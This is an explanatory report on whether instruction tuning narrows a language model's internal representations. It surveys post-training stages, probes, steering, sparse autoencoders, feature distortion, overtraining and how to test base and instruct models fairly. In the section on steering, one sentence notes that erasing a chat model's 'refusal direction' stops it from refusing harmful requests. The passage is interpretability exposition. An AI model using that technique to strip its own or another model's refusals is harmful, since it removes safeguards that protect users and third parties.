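# Does instruction tuning make a language model's internal representations less transferable?

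## What instruction tuning is, and what it means for a representation to transfer

A large language model is a neural network that takes text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Developers first train it only to predict the next token, using trillions of tokens of general text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which treats a question as text to continue. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, turns the same network into an instruct model (or chat model), which replies that the capital is Paris.

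People who study these networks' internals often build a tool on the base model and use it on the instruct model, or the reverse. If post-training makes the internal representations less general, tools built on an instruct model will transfer worse than tools built on its base model, and new training that starts from the instruct model may also work less well.

### From base model to instruct model

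Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect example conversations, each a request followed by a good response, and continue training the model on them with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. A chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens, marks where each turn begins and ends. Strictly speaking, "instruction tuning" is this stage alone, though people often use the phrase for all of post-training.

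SFT works token by token. The next stage scores whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. The language model then writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far:

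maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the reward model's score. π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from the start of the stage, and KL measures how much their output probabilities differ. A larger β keeps π closer to π_ref. The KL penalty compares only outputs, so it doesn't directly limit how far the internal activations move. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a reward model, by training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

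Many recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model again writes its own outputs, but an automatic check scores them, for instance by testing whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct.

The amount of data varies greatly. Lambert gives figures for OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose approach later models followed, and for Tülu 3, an open recipe that introduced RLVR. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives figures for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

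| Stage | InstructGPT (2022) | Tülu 3 (2024) | Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 10,000 examples | about 1 million examples | about 2.3 million reasoning traces |
| Preferences | 33,000 prompts for the reward model, 31,000 for RLHF | about 1 million pairs (DPO) | about 200,000 pairs (DPO) |
| RLVR | none | about 10,000 prompts | about 105,000 prompts |

By 2026 some developers had added a further step, in which they train a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, according to Lambert) and then train one student model to match them all. "Instruct model" can therefore mean anything from a lightly tuned model to one produced by a long series of training stages. Each stage changes the weights that hold what the model learned in pretraining. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, calls it a mistake to picture tuning as a removable filter on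 a neutral core.

A base model may already have been trained on instruction data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model that went through 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" after pretraining, with instruction data and thinking traces deliberately included. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) attributes some odd results on Qwen2.5 to conversation data in its base model. Comparing such a base model with its instruct version probably understates the effect of instruction data. The comparison can also include the effects of other training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the reasoning line's SFT checkpoint, so a difference between Olmo 3 Instruct and the base model includes the effects of reasoning training. Olmo 3 is still unusually useful for these comparisons because its developers released a checkpoint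 after every training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists other models with a checkpoint for every stage, including OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and Zephyr.

### Representations and the tools that read them

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it holds one vector of numbers, the activations, for every token. Each layer adds its own result to the vector it receives, which *CircuitSteer* (2026) writes as h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l). This running sum is called the residual stream, and a token's representation at a given layer is its vector at that layer. In "The city of Paris is in France", for example, the last token's vector can carry information about whether the whole statement is true, because each token's vector includes information from earlier tokens.

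Much of the field assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this vector space. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls this assumption the linear representation hypothesis and gives gender, grammatical tense and honesty as examples. Finding a direction can be simple. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) find the truthfulness direction by taking the difference between a model's average activations on true statements and on false ones.

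A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept off the activations. For example, it might project the vector for a new statement onto the truthfulness direction and label the statement true if the result is high enough. Steering changes the activations h by adding a direction v with strength λ, so that h′ = h + λv. Galichin and colleagues recount that adding a "refusal direction" to a chat model's activations makes it refuse even harmless requests, and erasing that direction stops it from refusing harmful ones. Steering is a stronger test than probing because it shows that a change along the direction alters what the model does, whereas a successful probe shows that the information is present.

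A sparse autoencoder (SAE), unlike a probe, doesn't need labelled examples. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Galichin and colleagues trained, an encoder computes z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc), where TopK keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training minimizes the squared error between x and x̂. Their dictionaries hold 65,536 features, with k set to 100. Allowing so few active features pushes each one towards a single concept, so one feature might respond to text about Python programming. Each feature is also a direction, so it can be used for steering. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) takes the feature most active on 20 prompts about size and adds 50 times that feature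 at layer 20 of a Gemma 2 chat model.

### Four meanings of "transferable"

People use the word for at least four properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Transfer across data means that a probe trained on one dataset also works on another within the same model. This kind of transfer can fail badly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes to tell human-written from AI-written German texts and scored them with d′, which is 0 at chance and negative when the ordering is reversed. Probes trained on short chat messages separated held-out chats well, with a median d′ of 1.35 across models. Probes trained on newspaper articles and applied to the chats in the same Gemma 3 models had a median of −0.46, so the pattern they had learned as a sign of AI authorship indicated human authorship in the chats. Testing whether instruction tuning narrows representations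 in this sense requires measuring how much probe performance drops on new data in both the base and the instruct model, and comparing the two drops.

Transfer across models means taking a tool, such as a probe, steering vector or SAE, from one model and using it in another. Forward transfer goes from the base model to the instruct model, and backward transfer goes the other way. Researchers measure transfer by SAE reconstruction, probe accuracy or steering effects, usually as recovery, which is the share of the effect of a tool made for the target model that the transferred tool reproduces. Results can depend on the direction. When Du and colleagues copied internal states between models while the models judged factual statements, base-model states nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. A researcher who had run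 only the backward test could easily have reported a loss, but Du and colleagues conclude that the old knowledge representations still function after tuning and that tuning has developed new ones alongside them.

In the third meaning, a model's representations transfer if its weights are a good starting point for training on something new. The test is to fine-tune both models on the same task and compare their scores, or the amount of data each needs to reach a given score. A model could do well on this test even if every old probe failed, because the new training can also adjust for whatever changed in the representations.

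Finally, two models' representations may have the same shape. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another, and equals 1 when the arrangements differ at most by a rotation of the space. Effective rank describes the shape of a single model's representations by the number of dimensions they use in practice. Shape measures need no labels or task, but they are little help in predicting whether tools such as probes will transfer. If post-training only rotated the whole space, CKA would stay at 1, but a probe moved unchanged from the base model to the post-trained one would point in the wrong direction.

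### The narrowing hypothesis and its main rival

The narrowing hypothesis is that an instruct model's representations are useful for fewer tasks, inputs or models than those of its base model. The reasoning is that instruction-tuning data cover only a small part of what the pretraining data covered. If the hypothesis is right, tools built on the instruct model should transfer less well than tools built on the base model, and the instruct model should be a worse starting point for further training.

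A failed transfer can have several causes, so it doesn't by itself show that tuning narrowed the model's representations. Tuning may have destroyed old features, which would be narrowing. It may instead have added features that the base model lacks, so that the instruct model represents more than before and a tool borrowed from the base model misses the additions. Or the old features may all survive but become active on different inputs. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and argue that it accounts for much of what fine-tuning does.

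The main rival view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is older. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities" come almost entirely from pretraining, and that alignment teaches the model which formats to use with people. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in *LIMA* (2023) because fine-tuning a base model on just 1,000 examples had produced a competitive assistant. If the hypothesis is right, tuning should leave the representations largely intact.

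The hypothesis is loosely worded, and people have argued about it while meaning different things. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it in a way that experiments can test. They write C(T_δ | θ) for the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T when it has access to a model's weights θ. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that for many hard tasks this length is small when θ is a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest length, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound. On grade-school maths problems, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided, and a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. They used a version of that model from before midtraining, so the instruction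 data added during midtraining cannot explain the result.

Critics answer that a few examples rarely take a model to its best performance. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong for current models. He grants that a few thousand examples change a model a lot, but points out that reinforcement learning on maths problems also raises scores across various reasoning tests and takes up a growing share of the computing used for training. The definition used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues accounts for part of this objection, since it allows a longer program for a higher target score.

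Their result puts an upper bound on the information needed to bring out an ability, but not on how much an actual post-training run, with millions of examples, overwrites, so it is weaker evidence about narrowing than it seems. Their comparison of starting points is some evidence against narrowing. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score, while for the post-trained model anything beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. But post-training had already included the training data for that benchmark, which may explain part of the difference between the two models.

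### Narrower answers and narrower representations

Much of the intuition that tuning narrows a model comes from reading its answers, which may not reflect everything the model represents. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) illustrates this by giving a model the prompt "Name a shade of blue" 100 times. A model that gave the same shade every time might still represent all the others, and a probe could find them. Variety can disappear only in the last steps of the computation, which determine how the information in the model's layers affects its answer.

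Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of variety in Olmo 3 stage by stage, sampling 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and computing how far apart the answers were in meaning. The final reasoning model kept 38% of the base model's diversity and the final instruct model kept 34%, while models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Some of the loss came from wrong answers disappearing. When they counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one coding benchmark and 83% on an instruction-following benchmark. Vocabulary often became more varied even as answers grew more alike in meaning, as happened with stories. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can increase or decrease diversity, depending on the model and the dataset.

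Karouzos and colleagues found that switching off the reasoning model's written-out reasoning did not bring the variety back, and they conclude that the collapse is in the weights. That is a fair conclusion, but they measured only text, and the weights include everything that turns representations into answers. The collapse could therefore be in that part of the model rather than in the representations.

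Laubrock's experiments measured both models' internal representations and their answers. On negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes identified the truth almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models' answers did not reflect it until post-training corrected them. In a separate study, Laubrock fine-tuned a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of who wrote a news text. The extra judgments improved the model's answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries and reversed its answers about chat messages, while probe results at the text itself barely changed. Representations and answers are not fully separate, however. When Laubrock traced the correction for negated statements through four models, the representation of the statement itself contributed in the earlier layers, strongly so in one model.

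## Why instruction tuning might narrow representations, and why it might not

The loss in supervised fine-tuning depends only on the example conversations. A base model may have a feature that separates Danish from Norwegian. If none of the conversations need that feature, the loss neither rewards nor penalizes the model for keeping it. Whether the feature survives depends on how gradient descent moves the weights, and there are theories and experiments to support either outcome. Most of the experiments measure test scores or pretraining loss, not representations, so they are better reasons to expect narrowing than evidence that it happens.

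### Feature distortion

To adapt a pretrained image model to a new classification task, people usually attach a new output layer, the head, with random starting weights. They then train either the head alone (linear probing) or the whole network (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning usually works better on test images that resemble the training images. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that it can work worse on images unlike the training images, because the features and the head change at the same time.

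A model with two inputs is enough to show the effect. Let f(x) = v(b·x), where b is the feature extractor and v is the head. Suppose the right answer for any input is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already found ideal features, b = (1, 1). The ideal head is then v = 1, but suppose a new head starts at v = 0.2. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with the answer 1.

The model's first answer is 0.2, so training has to raise v·b₁ to 1. With the squared loss L = (v·b₁ − 1)², the gradients are:

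∂L/∂v = 2(v·b₁ − 1)·b₁

∂L/∂b₁ = 2(v·b₁ − 1)·v

∂L/∂b₂ = 0

The value of b₂ stays fixed because the second number in the training input is zero, while v and b₁ both rise. In the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow, v² and b₁² rise at the same rate, so v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of 0.04 − 1 = −0.96. Training ends when v·b₁ = 1, and solving these two equations gives v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.26. On the unseen input (0, 1), the model therefore outputs v·b₂ ≈ 0.79 instead of 1. Training v alone would have raised it to 1 and made the outputs for both inputs correct.

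Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Tuning has stretched the features in the direction of the training data and left them as they were in other directions. The model gets (0, 1) wrong even though b₂ is unchanged, because the head has settled at a value that suits the stretched b₁. A probe fitted to the original features would still read (0, 1) correctly but would misread (1, 0), the input that resembles the tuning data. A new probe fitted to the tuned model on inputs like (1, 0) would misread (0, 1).

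Their general theorem covers linear models with many inputs and features, where the training examples span only part of the input space. It gives a lower bound on the error for unfamiliar inputs. With good enough pretrained features, the bound grows with

φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²|

where v₀ is the starting head and v\* the ideal one. The bound holds at every moment of training, so stopping early doesn't avoid the problem.

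Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on ten pairs of image datasets. On unfamiliar images, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy and linear probing 66.2%. Fitting the head first and then training everything did best, at 68.9%. On one animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features an average distance of 0.0188 for images like the training set and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones, a small difference in the predicted direction. Fitting the head first moved the features only about a twentieth as far. The effect depends on starting with good features. With a weaker pretrained model, full fine-tuning reached 71% accuracy on unfamiliar images and linear probing 66%.

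*EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) reports that, on brain recordings, full fine-tuning with a new random head did worse than a frozen probe in 28 of 109 conditions. One model lost accuracy in 19 of its 24 conditions, while another gained in 19 of 25. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion but doesn't test that explanation by fitting the head first.

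Instruction tuning is a much milder case because it starts with the pretrained output layer, the matrix that turns a model's last vector into token probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning also uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. In the example above, a head that starts at 0.9 instead of 0.2 ends at about 0.95, and if it starts at 1, training changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that with perfect features, full fine-tuning keeps the error on unfamiliar inputs at zero throughout if linear probing sets the head first. The special tokens of a chat template may be a partial exception, since a base model may have had little training in predicting them.

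Fitting the head first gives less protection against distortion when the new task needs a feature that the base model lacks. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) simulated a network that had learned 20 of the 21 features a task needs. Fitting the head first made those 20 features compensate for the missing one, so the head's weights were wrong for the final solution. When the whole network was then trained and developed the new feature, the head had to readjust and the old features were distorted too, about as much as in ordinary full fine-tuning. How much distortion matters for instruct models therefore depends on how much of what instruction tuning teaches is new to the base model.

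### Format specialization

A model can also learn the format of its training examples before anything else, then apply it to tasks that need a different format. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter language model, on RTE, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another and answer "True" or "False". During training, they tested the model on trivia questions, with one solved example in each prompt. After 300 steps, 90% of its answers were "True" or "False". Its accuracy on these questions fell from 17.6% before fine-tuning to 0.15% after. Scores dropped to nearly zero on six of the eight tasks they tested, and the other two had the same answer format as RTE.

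To see when the model learns the format, they shuffled the labels in the training set. The model can still learn from the shuffled data that the answer is "True" or "False", but not which is correct. At the first training step, the gradients from the shuffled and real data pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. By step 400 the similarity had fallen to about 0.2. So the model's first updates were almost entirely about format.

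Their remedy, ProMoT, uses this timing. They first freeze the model and train a soft prompt, a short series of learned vectors placed before the input. The soft prompt absorbs most of the format. They then freeze it and train the model with it attached, removing it for other tasks. A model trained this way on RTE scored 92.8% on that task, slightly above ordinary fine-tuning, and kept its trivia accuracy at 17.6%. Training on English–French translation with ProMoT even raised the English-to-German score from 4.0 to 15.5 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

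This shows that a model can learn the task without losing its other abilities. But ProMoT is a separate training run that produces different weights, so the result doesn't show that the model from ordinary fine-tuning still had those abilities internally. As with the shades of blue, finding out would require probing that model.

Newer models still show the behaviour. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on particular skills cut general capability scores by 33.2 percentage points on average. On questions that combined maths with format instructions, tuning on maths raised the share of correct answers from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following the format instructions. The effect may depend on which weights change. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) studied simplified attention models fine-tuned to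 do one regression task without examples in the prompt. Changing only the value matrices, which determine what information attention passes on, best preserved the models' ability to learn a different task from examples in the prompt.

Instruction tuning uses a far wider range of answers than "True" and "False", so a collapse this complete is unlikely. But nearly all of its examples share a chat template and the voice of a helpful assistant. If format specialization affects the representations, the damage should appear within the first few hundred steps and should depend on format. For example, a probe might work on a passage inside a user's message but fail on the same passage as plain text.

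### Sensitivity that grows with pretraining

The same amount of tuning can damage some base models more than others. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of several pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a dataset of assistant conversations. The base model kept improving as pretraining went on. After tuning, though, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on general benchmarks. It was no better than a tuned checkpoint with half as much pretraining. The researchers call this decline catastrophic overtraining.

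The decline found in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo did not appear in the 7-billion-parameter version, which was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The larger model may not have been trained for long enough to show it. Three trillion tokens is about 3,000 per parameter for the smaller model but only about 430 for the larger one. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, so some widely used models are not far below the level at which the smaller OLMo got worse. However, nobody has shown that tokens per parameter is the right way to compare models.

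For more control, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They first added random noise to the weights, and noise of a fixed size did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate (the size of each training step) also did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. Even with the best learning rate for each task, longer pretraining eventually made models worse at predicting general text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks, and worse at the task itself on two.

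Their theory explains this with a two-layer linear network that learns a map from inputs to outputs. The map is a sum of d separate features with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d, and the network learns them one at a time, strongest first. Learning feature n lowers the pretraining loss by σₙ². But it also gives the network larger weights, and noise with variance γ² on every weight then adds about 2dγ²σₙ to the loss. The net change in the loss is

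(2dγ² − σₙ)·σₙ

so each further feature makes the noisy model worse once σₙ falls below 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, that threshold is 0.5. A feature of strength 0.8 saves 0.64 and costs 0.40, so it is worth learning. A feature of strength 0.3 saves 0.09 and costs 0.15.

In this theory, fine-tuning means learning a second map with the same features at different strengths. Changing a feature's strength from its pretraining value adds the square of the change to the pretraining loss. If the new strength is more than twice the old one, this increase is larger than the reduction from learning the feature during pretraining, and the model would have done better on the pretraining task if it had never learned the feature. A feature that the network hasn't learned by the end of pretraining stays at zero during tuning, so tuning can't increase the pretraining loss through it.

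In this theory, each feature keeps its direction and changes only in strength, which isn't really narrowing. A probe that ranks inputs along that direction would still work. The theory therefore shows how a tuned model can get much worse at its old task while keeping all the information a probe uses.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute part of the problem to the end of pretraining, when developers usually lower the learning rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, they found that lowering it makes the model sharper, meaning that a small change in the weights raises the loss more. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, had a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, and its sharpness stayed flat during that period. When the learning rate fell, sharpness rose steeply, and so did the amount that the model forgot in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also began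 to move its representations further from the base model's. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

The learning rate probably doesn't fully explain why longer training makes models more fragile. When Springer and colleagues trained small models, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, and the longer runs still produced more fragile models.

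### Small changes to the weights

Sharpness and the size of the change combine in a simple way. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the increase in pretraining loss after tuning as

½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

where Δ is the change in the weights and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of that change. Doubling the curvature doubles the forgetting, while doubling the distance quadruples it. The approximation holds only for small changes. Within that range, a model can be fragile and still lose very little if tuning doesn't move it far.

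Developers can partly control both factors. Watts and colleagues trained an existing 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on a further 50 billion tokens, using a method that favours low curvature. It then forgot 31% less during fine-tuning on maths than the same model trained with the standard recipe.

Choosing a lower learning rate can be enough to reduce the distance. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use software tools under two settings. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a set of older abilities. They use this result to dispute the view that supervised fine-tuning causes forgetting mainly because its examples come from outside the model. If an instruct model does much worse than its base model, the cause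 may therefore be the settings of that training run rather than instruction tuning itself.

Rofin and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they looked at representations. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each on assistant conversations, at several learning rates. To measure how far the representations had moved, they computed the average angle between the main directions of variation in the residual stream before and after tuning. At the same training loss, higher learning rates gave larger angles and lower scores on general benchmarks.

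They explain this by looking at single training steps. The angle grows roughly in proportion to the length of the step, but each extra bit of length reduces the loss by less. Many short steps therefore reach a given loss with less total movement than a few long ones. Even at the lowest learning rates, the models do somewhat worse on general benchmarks.

A low learning rate doesn't by itself guarantee that a model keeps its abilities, though. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) briefly fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on reasoning examples. The model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher learning rate and to 40.5% at the lower one. A second pass through the data at the lower rate brought maths accuracy close to that of the higher-rate run, but instruction following only recovered to 41.6%. These runs were short and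 didn't stop at equal training loss, so they don't directly contradict Rofin and colleagues.

It is also unclear how much a given angle matters. Turning a direction by 20 degrees leaves a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the original, and many probes would still work after that change. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a case in which they did.

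### Varied instruction data

Feature distortion happens because the training inputs cover only some directions. In the two-input example, adding a second training pair, the input (0, 1) with the answer 1, removes the distortion. The gradients for b₁ and b₂ are then equal, so they rise together. Training ends at v ≈ 0.86 and b ≈ (1.16, 1.16), and both answers are right. The features have changed in scale but not in direction.

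A modern instruction dataset spans many subjects, so it covers far more directions than a single task does. Some of it also resembles the pretraining data. Watts and colleagues found that their low-curvature method helped least when they fine-tuned on Tülu 3's instruction data. They suggest that these data are closer to the pretraining text than the maths, code and music datasets are, which would mean there was less forgetting to prevent.

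Wang and colleagues provide a small test of whether more varied tuning tasks help. Tuning on RTE alone lowered the average score on their eight other tasks by 2.1 points, and tuning on English–French translation alone lowered it by 8.4. Tuning on both raised it by 2.5, but the entire gain came from CB, a task very similar to RTE, where the score rose from 46.4% to 80.4%. On the other seven tasks, the average fell by about 2 points, compared with about 6 after tuning on RTE alone, so tuning on two tasks did much less harm than tuning on one, but still did some. In both cases, the model almost lost the ability to summarize, a task that had its own format.

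An instruction dataset can vary in subject matter without varying in format. It can cover chemistry, poetry and tax law and still present all of it as a user's request with an assistant's reply. I would therefore be least confident that varied instruction data protect a model's representations of text that looks nothing like a conversation.

### Reuse of existing features

Gradient descent changes a feature only as far as the change lowers the loss. If the base model already has most of what a good assistant needs, instruction tuning may lower the loss mostly by using those features differently and adding a few new ones. This is consistent with experiments by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, in which a few thousand bits were enough to bring out a pretrained model's maths ability.

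Boursier and Flammarion prove that new features can develop without harming old ones, at least in a simple network. Their network has neurons for all the features it learned in pretraining, one spare neuron with very small weights, and an output layer that trains much faster than the rest. Under these conditions, the spare neuron changes direction far more quickly than the others, because an update of the same size turns a short vector further than a long one. It learns the missing feature before the old ones have moved noticeably. The number of examples needed grows with the size of the input but not with the number of features already learned, whereas a network starting from scratch would need more examples for each additional feature.

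Real post-training doesn't normally give the output layer a much higher learning rate, so the proof doesn't apply directly. Reinforcement learning partly resembles the proof's setting, however. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, tracked how quickly each part of a model approached its final weights and found that the output layer was fastest. This result shows when each part changed but not how much, so the other layers could still have changed a great deal.

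Tomihari's analysis also shows how answers can become less varied while the features don't change. The vectors that a model computes for different texts tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another. So when training rewards a token in one context, part of the update makes that token more likely in other contexts too. This part works through the output layer alone, and it makes the model more confident in what it already tended to write.

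### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | Effect on features | Measurable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distortion | Features stretch unevenly | Base-model probes misread text that resembles the tuning data; probes fitted on chats in the instruct model generalize worse to other text than the same probes in the base model |
| Format specialization | Features become tied to a format, or the model stops using them outside it | Losses appear in the first few hundred steps; a tool works in one format and fails in another |
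| Sensitivity after long pretraining | The same tuning shifts features further | Later pretraining checkpoints lose more, both from tuning and from random noise of equal size |
| Small weight changes | Features stay close to the base model's | Tools transfer well in both directions, and better after gentler tuning to the same loss |
| Varied instruction data | Features change evenly or very little | Transfer losses shrink as the range of tasks and formats grows |
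| Reuse of existing features | Old features stay and new ones join them | Base-model tools recover most of a native tool's effect in the instruct model; tools for new features fail in the base model |

Several of these can be true of the same model. A long-pretrained model might be fragile but still keep nearly all its features because its developers tuned it gently on varied data. A probe can also fail when a feature has only changed in scale, because the change pushes the probe's readings past its threshold. Boursier and Flammarion address this by refitting the output layer before testing the tuned features on the pretraining task, so they count a feature as damaged only if no new output layer can compensate for the change.

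## How to set up a fair test between a base model and its instruct model

A probe or steering direction can fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to instruction tuning. The prompt may contain special tokens that the base model never learned, the chosen layer may suit only one of the models, or the target model may not respond to any direction for that concept. A fair test has to rule these out. The steps, in order, are to:

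1. choose a pair of models, with the checkpoints between them if the developer released any;
2. choose the input texts and their format;
3. choose a layer and a token position;
4. build the same tool in both models from the same texts;
5. test each tool in each model, which gives four combinations;
6. compare the results with the native tool (the one built in the model under test) and with random directions.

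### The pair and its checkpoints

The base model should be the checkpoint that developers fine-tuned to make the instruct model, and model names don't always identify it. *Coopshift* (2026) compares base, SFT and aligned checkpoints from seven model families. The SFT version of SmolLM2 started from a checkpoint with an 8,000-token context, but the paper compares it with the final published base model, so any difference between the two isn't due to fine-tuning alone.

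Checkpoints from each training stage help show when a change occurred. Laubrock found that the change in how models judged authorship appeared during supervised fine-tuning in the two models that had such checkpoints. *Answering in the User's Variety* gives the exact names of several of these checkpoint series and records a hash of every download so that others can get the same files.

| Series | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
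|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo-2-1124-7B | OLMo-2-1124-7B-SFT | OLMo-2-1124-7B-DPO | OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct |
| Olmo 3 7B | Olmo-3-1025-7B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
| Tülu 3 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B |
| Zephyr 7B | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | mistral-7b-sft-beta | zephyr-7b-beta | same as DPO |

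Some base models have already seen instruction data, so it also helps to check how much the base model behaves like an assistant. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 maths questions with no template and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so it was closest to a pure text predictor.

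### Input texts and the chat template

The choice of input alone can decide the result. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared models by which texts each one represents as similar. For each of 2,048 web texts, they took the last token's vector at one layer of the first model and found the ten other texts with the most similar vectors. They did the same at a layer of the second model and counted how many of the ten texts matched. If seven match, that text scores 0.7, and the average over all texts is the score for the two layers. Texts picked at random would score about 0.005.

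On web text, the representations of Gemma-2-9B and its instruct version matched well at corresponding layers throughout the network. On prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction following, the late layers matched much less. Testing on only one of these kinds of text would therefore have given a misleading estimate of how much tuning changed the representations.

Wolfram and Schein suggest that instruction tuning targets what the late layers do, while the early layers parse the input in both models. The choice of token may also matter, because at the end of an instruction the instruct model is about to begin a reply, whereas the base model may be about to continue the instruction. The late layers prepare the next token, so they could differ even if both models represented the instruction equally well.

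High similarity can be just as misleading. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings, the early and late layers of different models had many neighbours in common, mostly because they grouped strings by their last few characters.

The chat template also complicates the test because a base model may not be able to follow it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model writes gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), however, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model already follows its template. Each base model therefore needs checking, even within one family.

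The choice of prompt template can change scores greatly. Liu and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths benchmarks with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with the one from DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The model's weights were the same each time, so someone who compared it with a tuned model using the wrong template would have credited tuning with abilities that the base model already had.

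Leaving out the template altogether also has a drawback. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) used a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. Of the features it found only in the chat model, 40% were active mainly on template tokens, so a test on plain text would miss most of what those features do.

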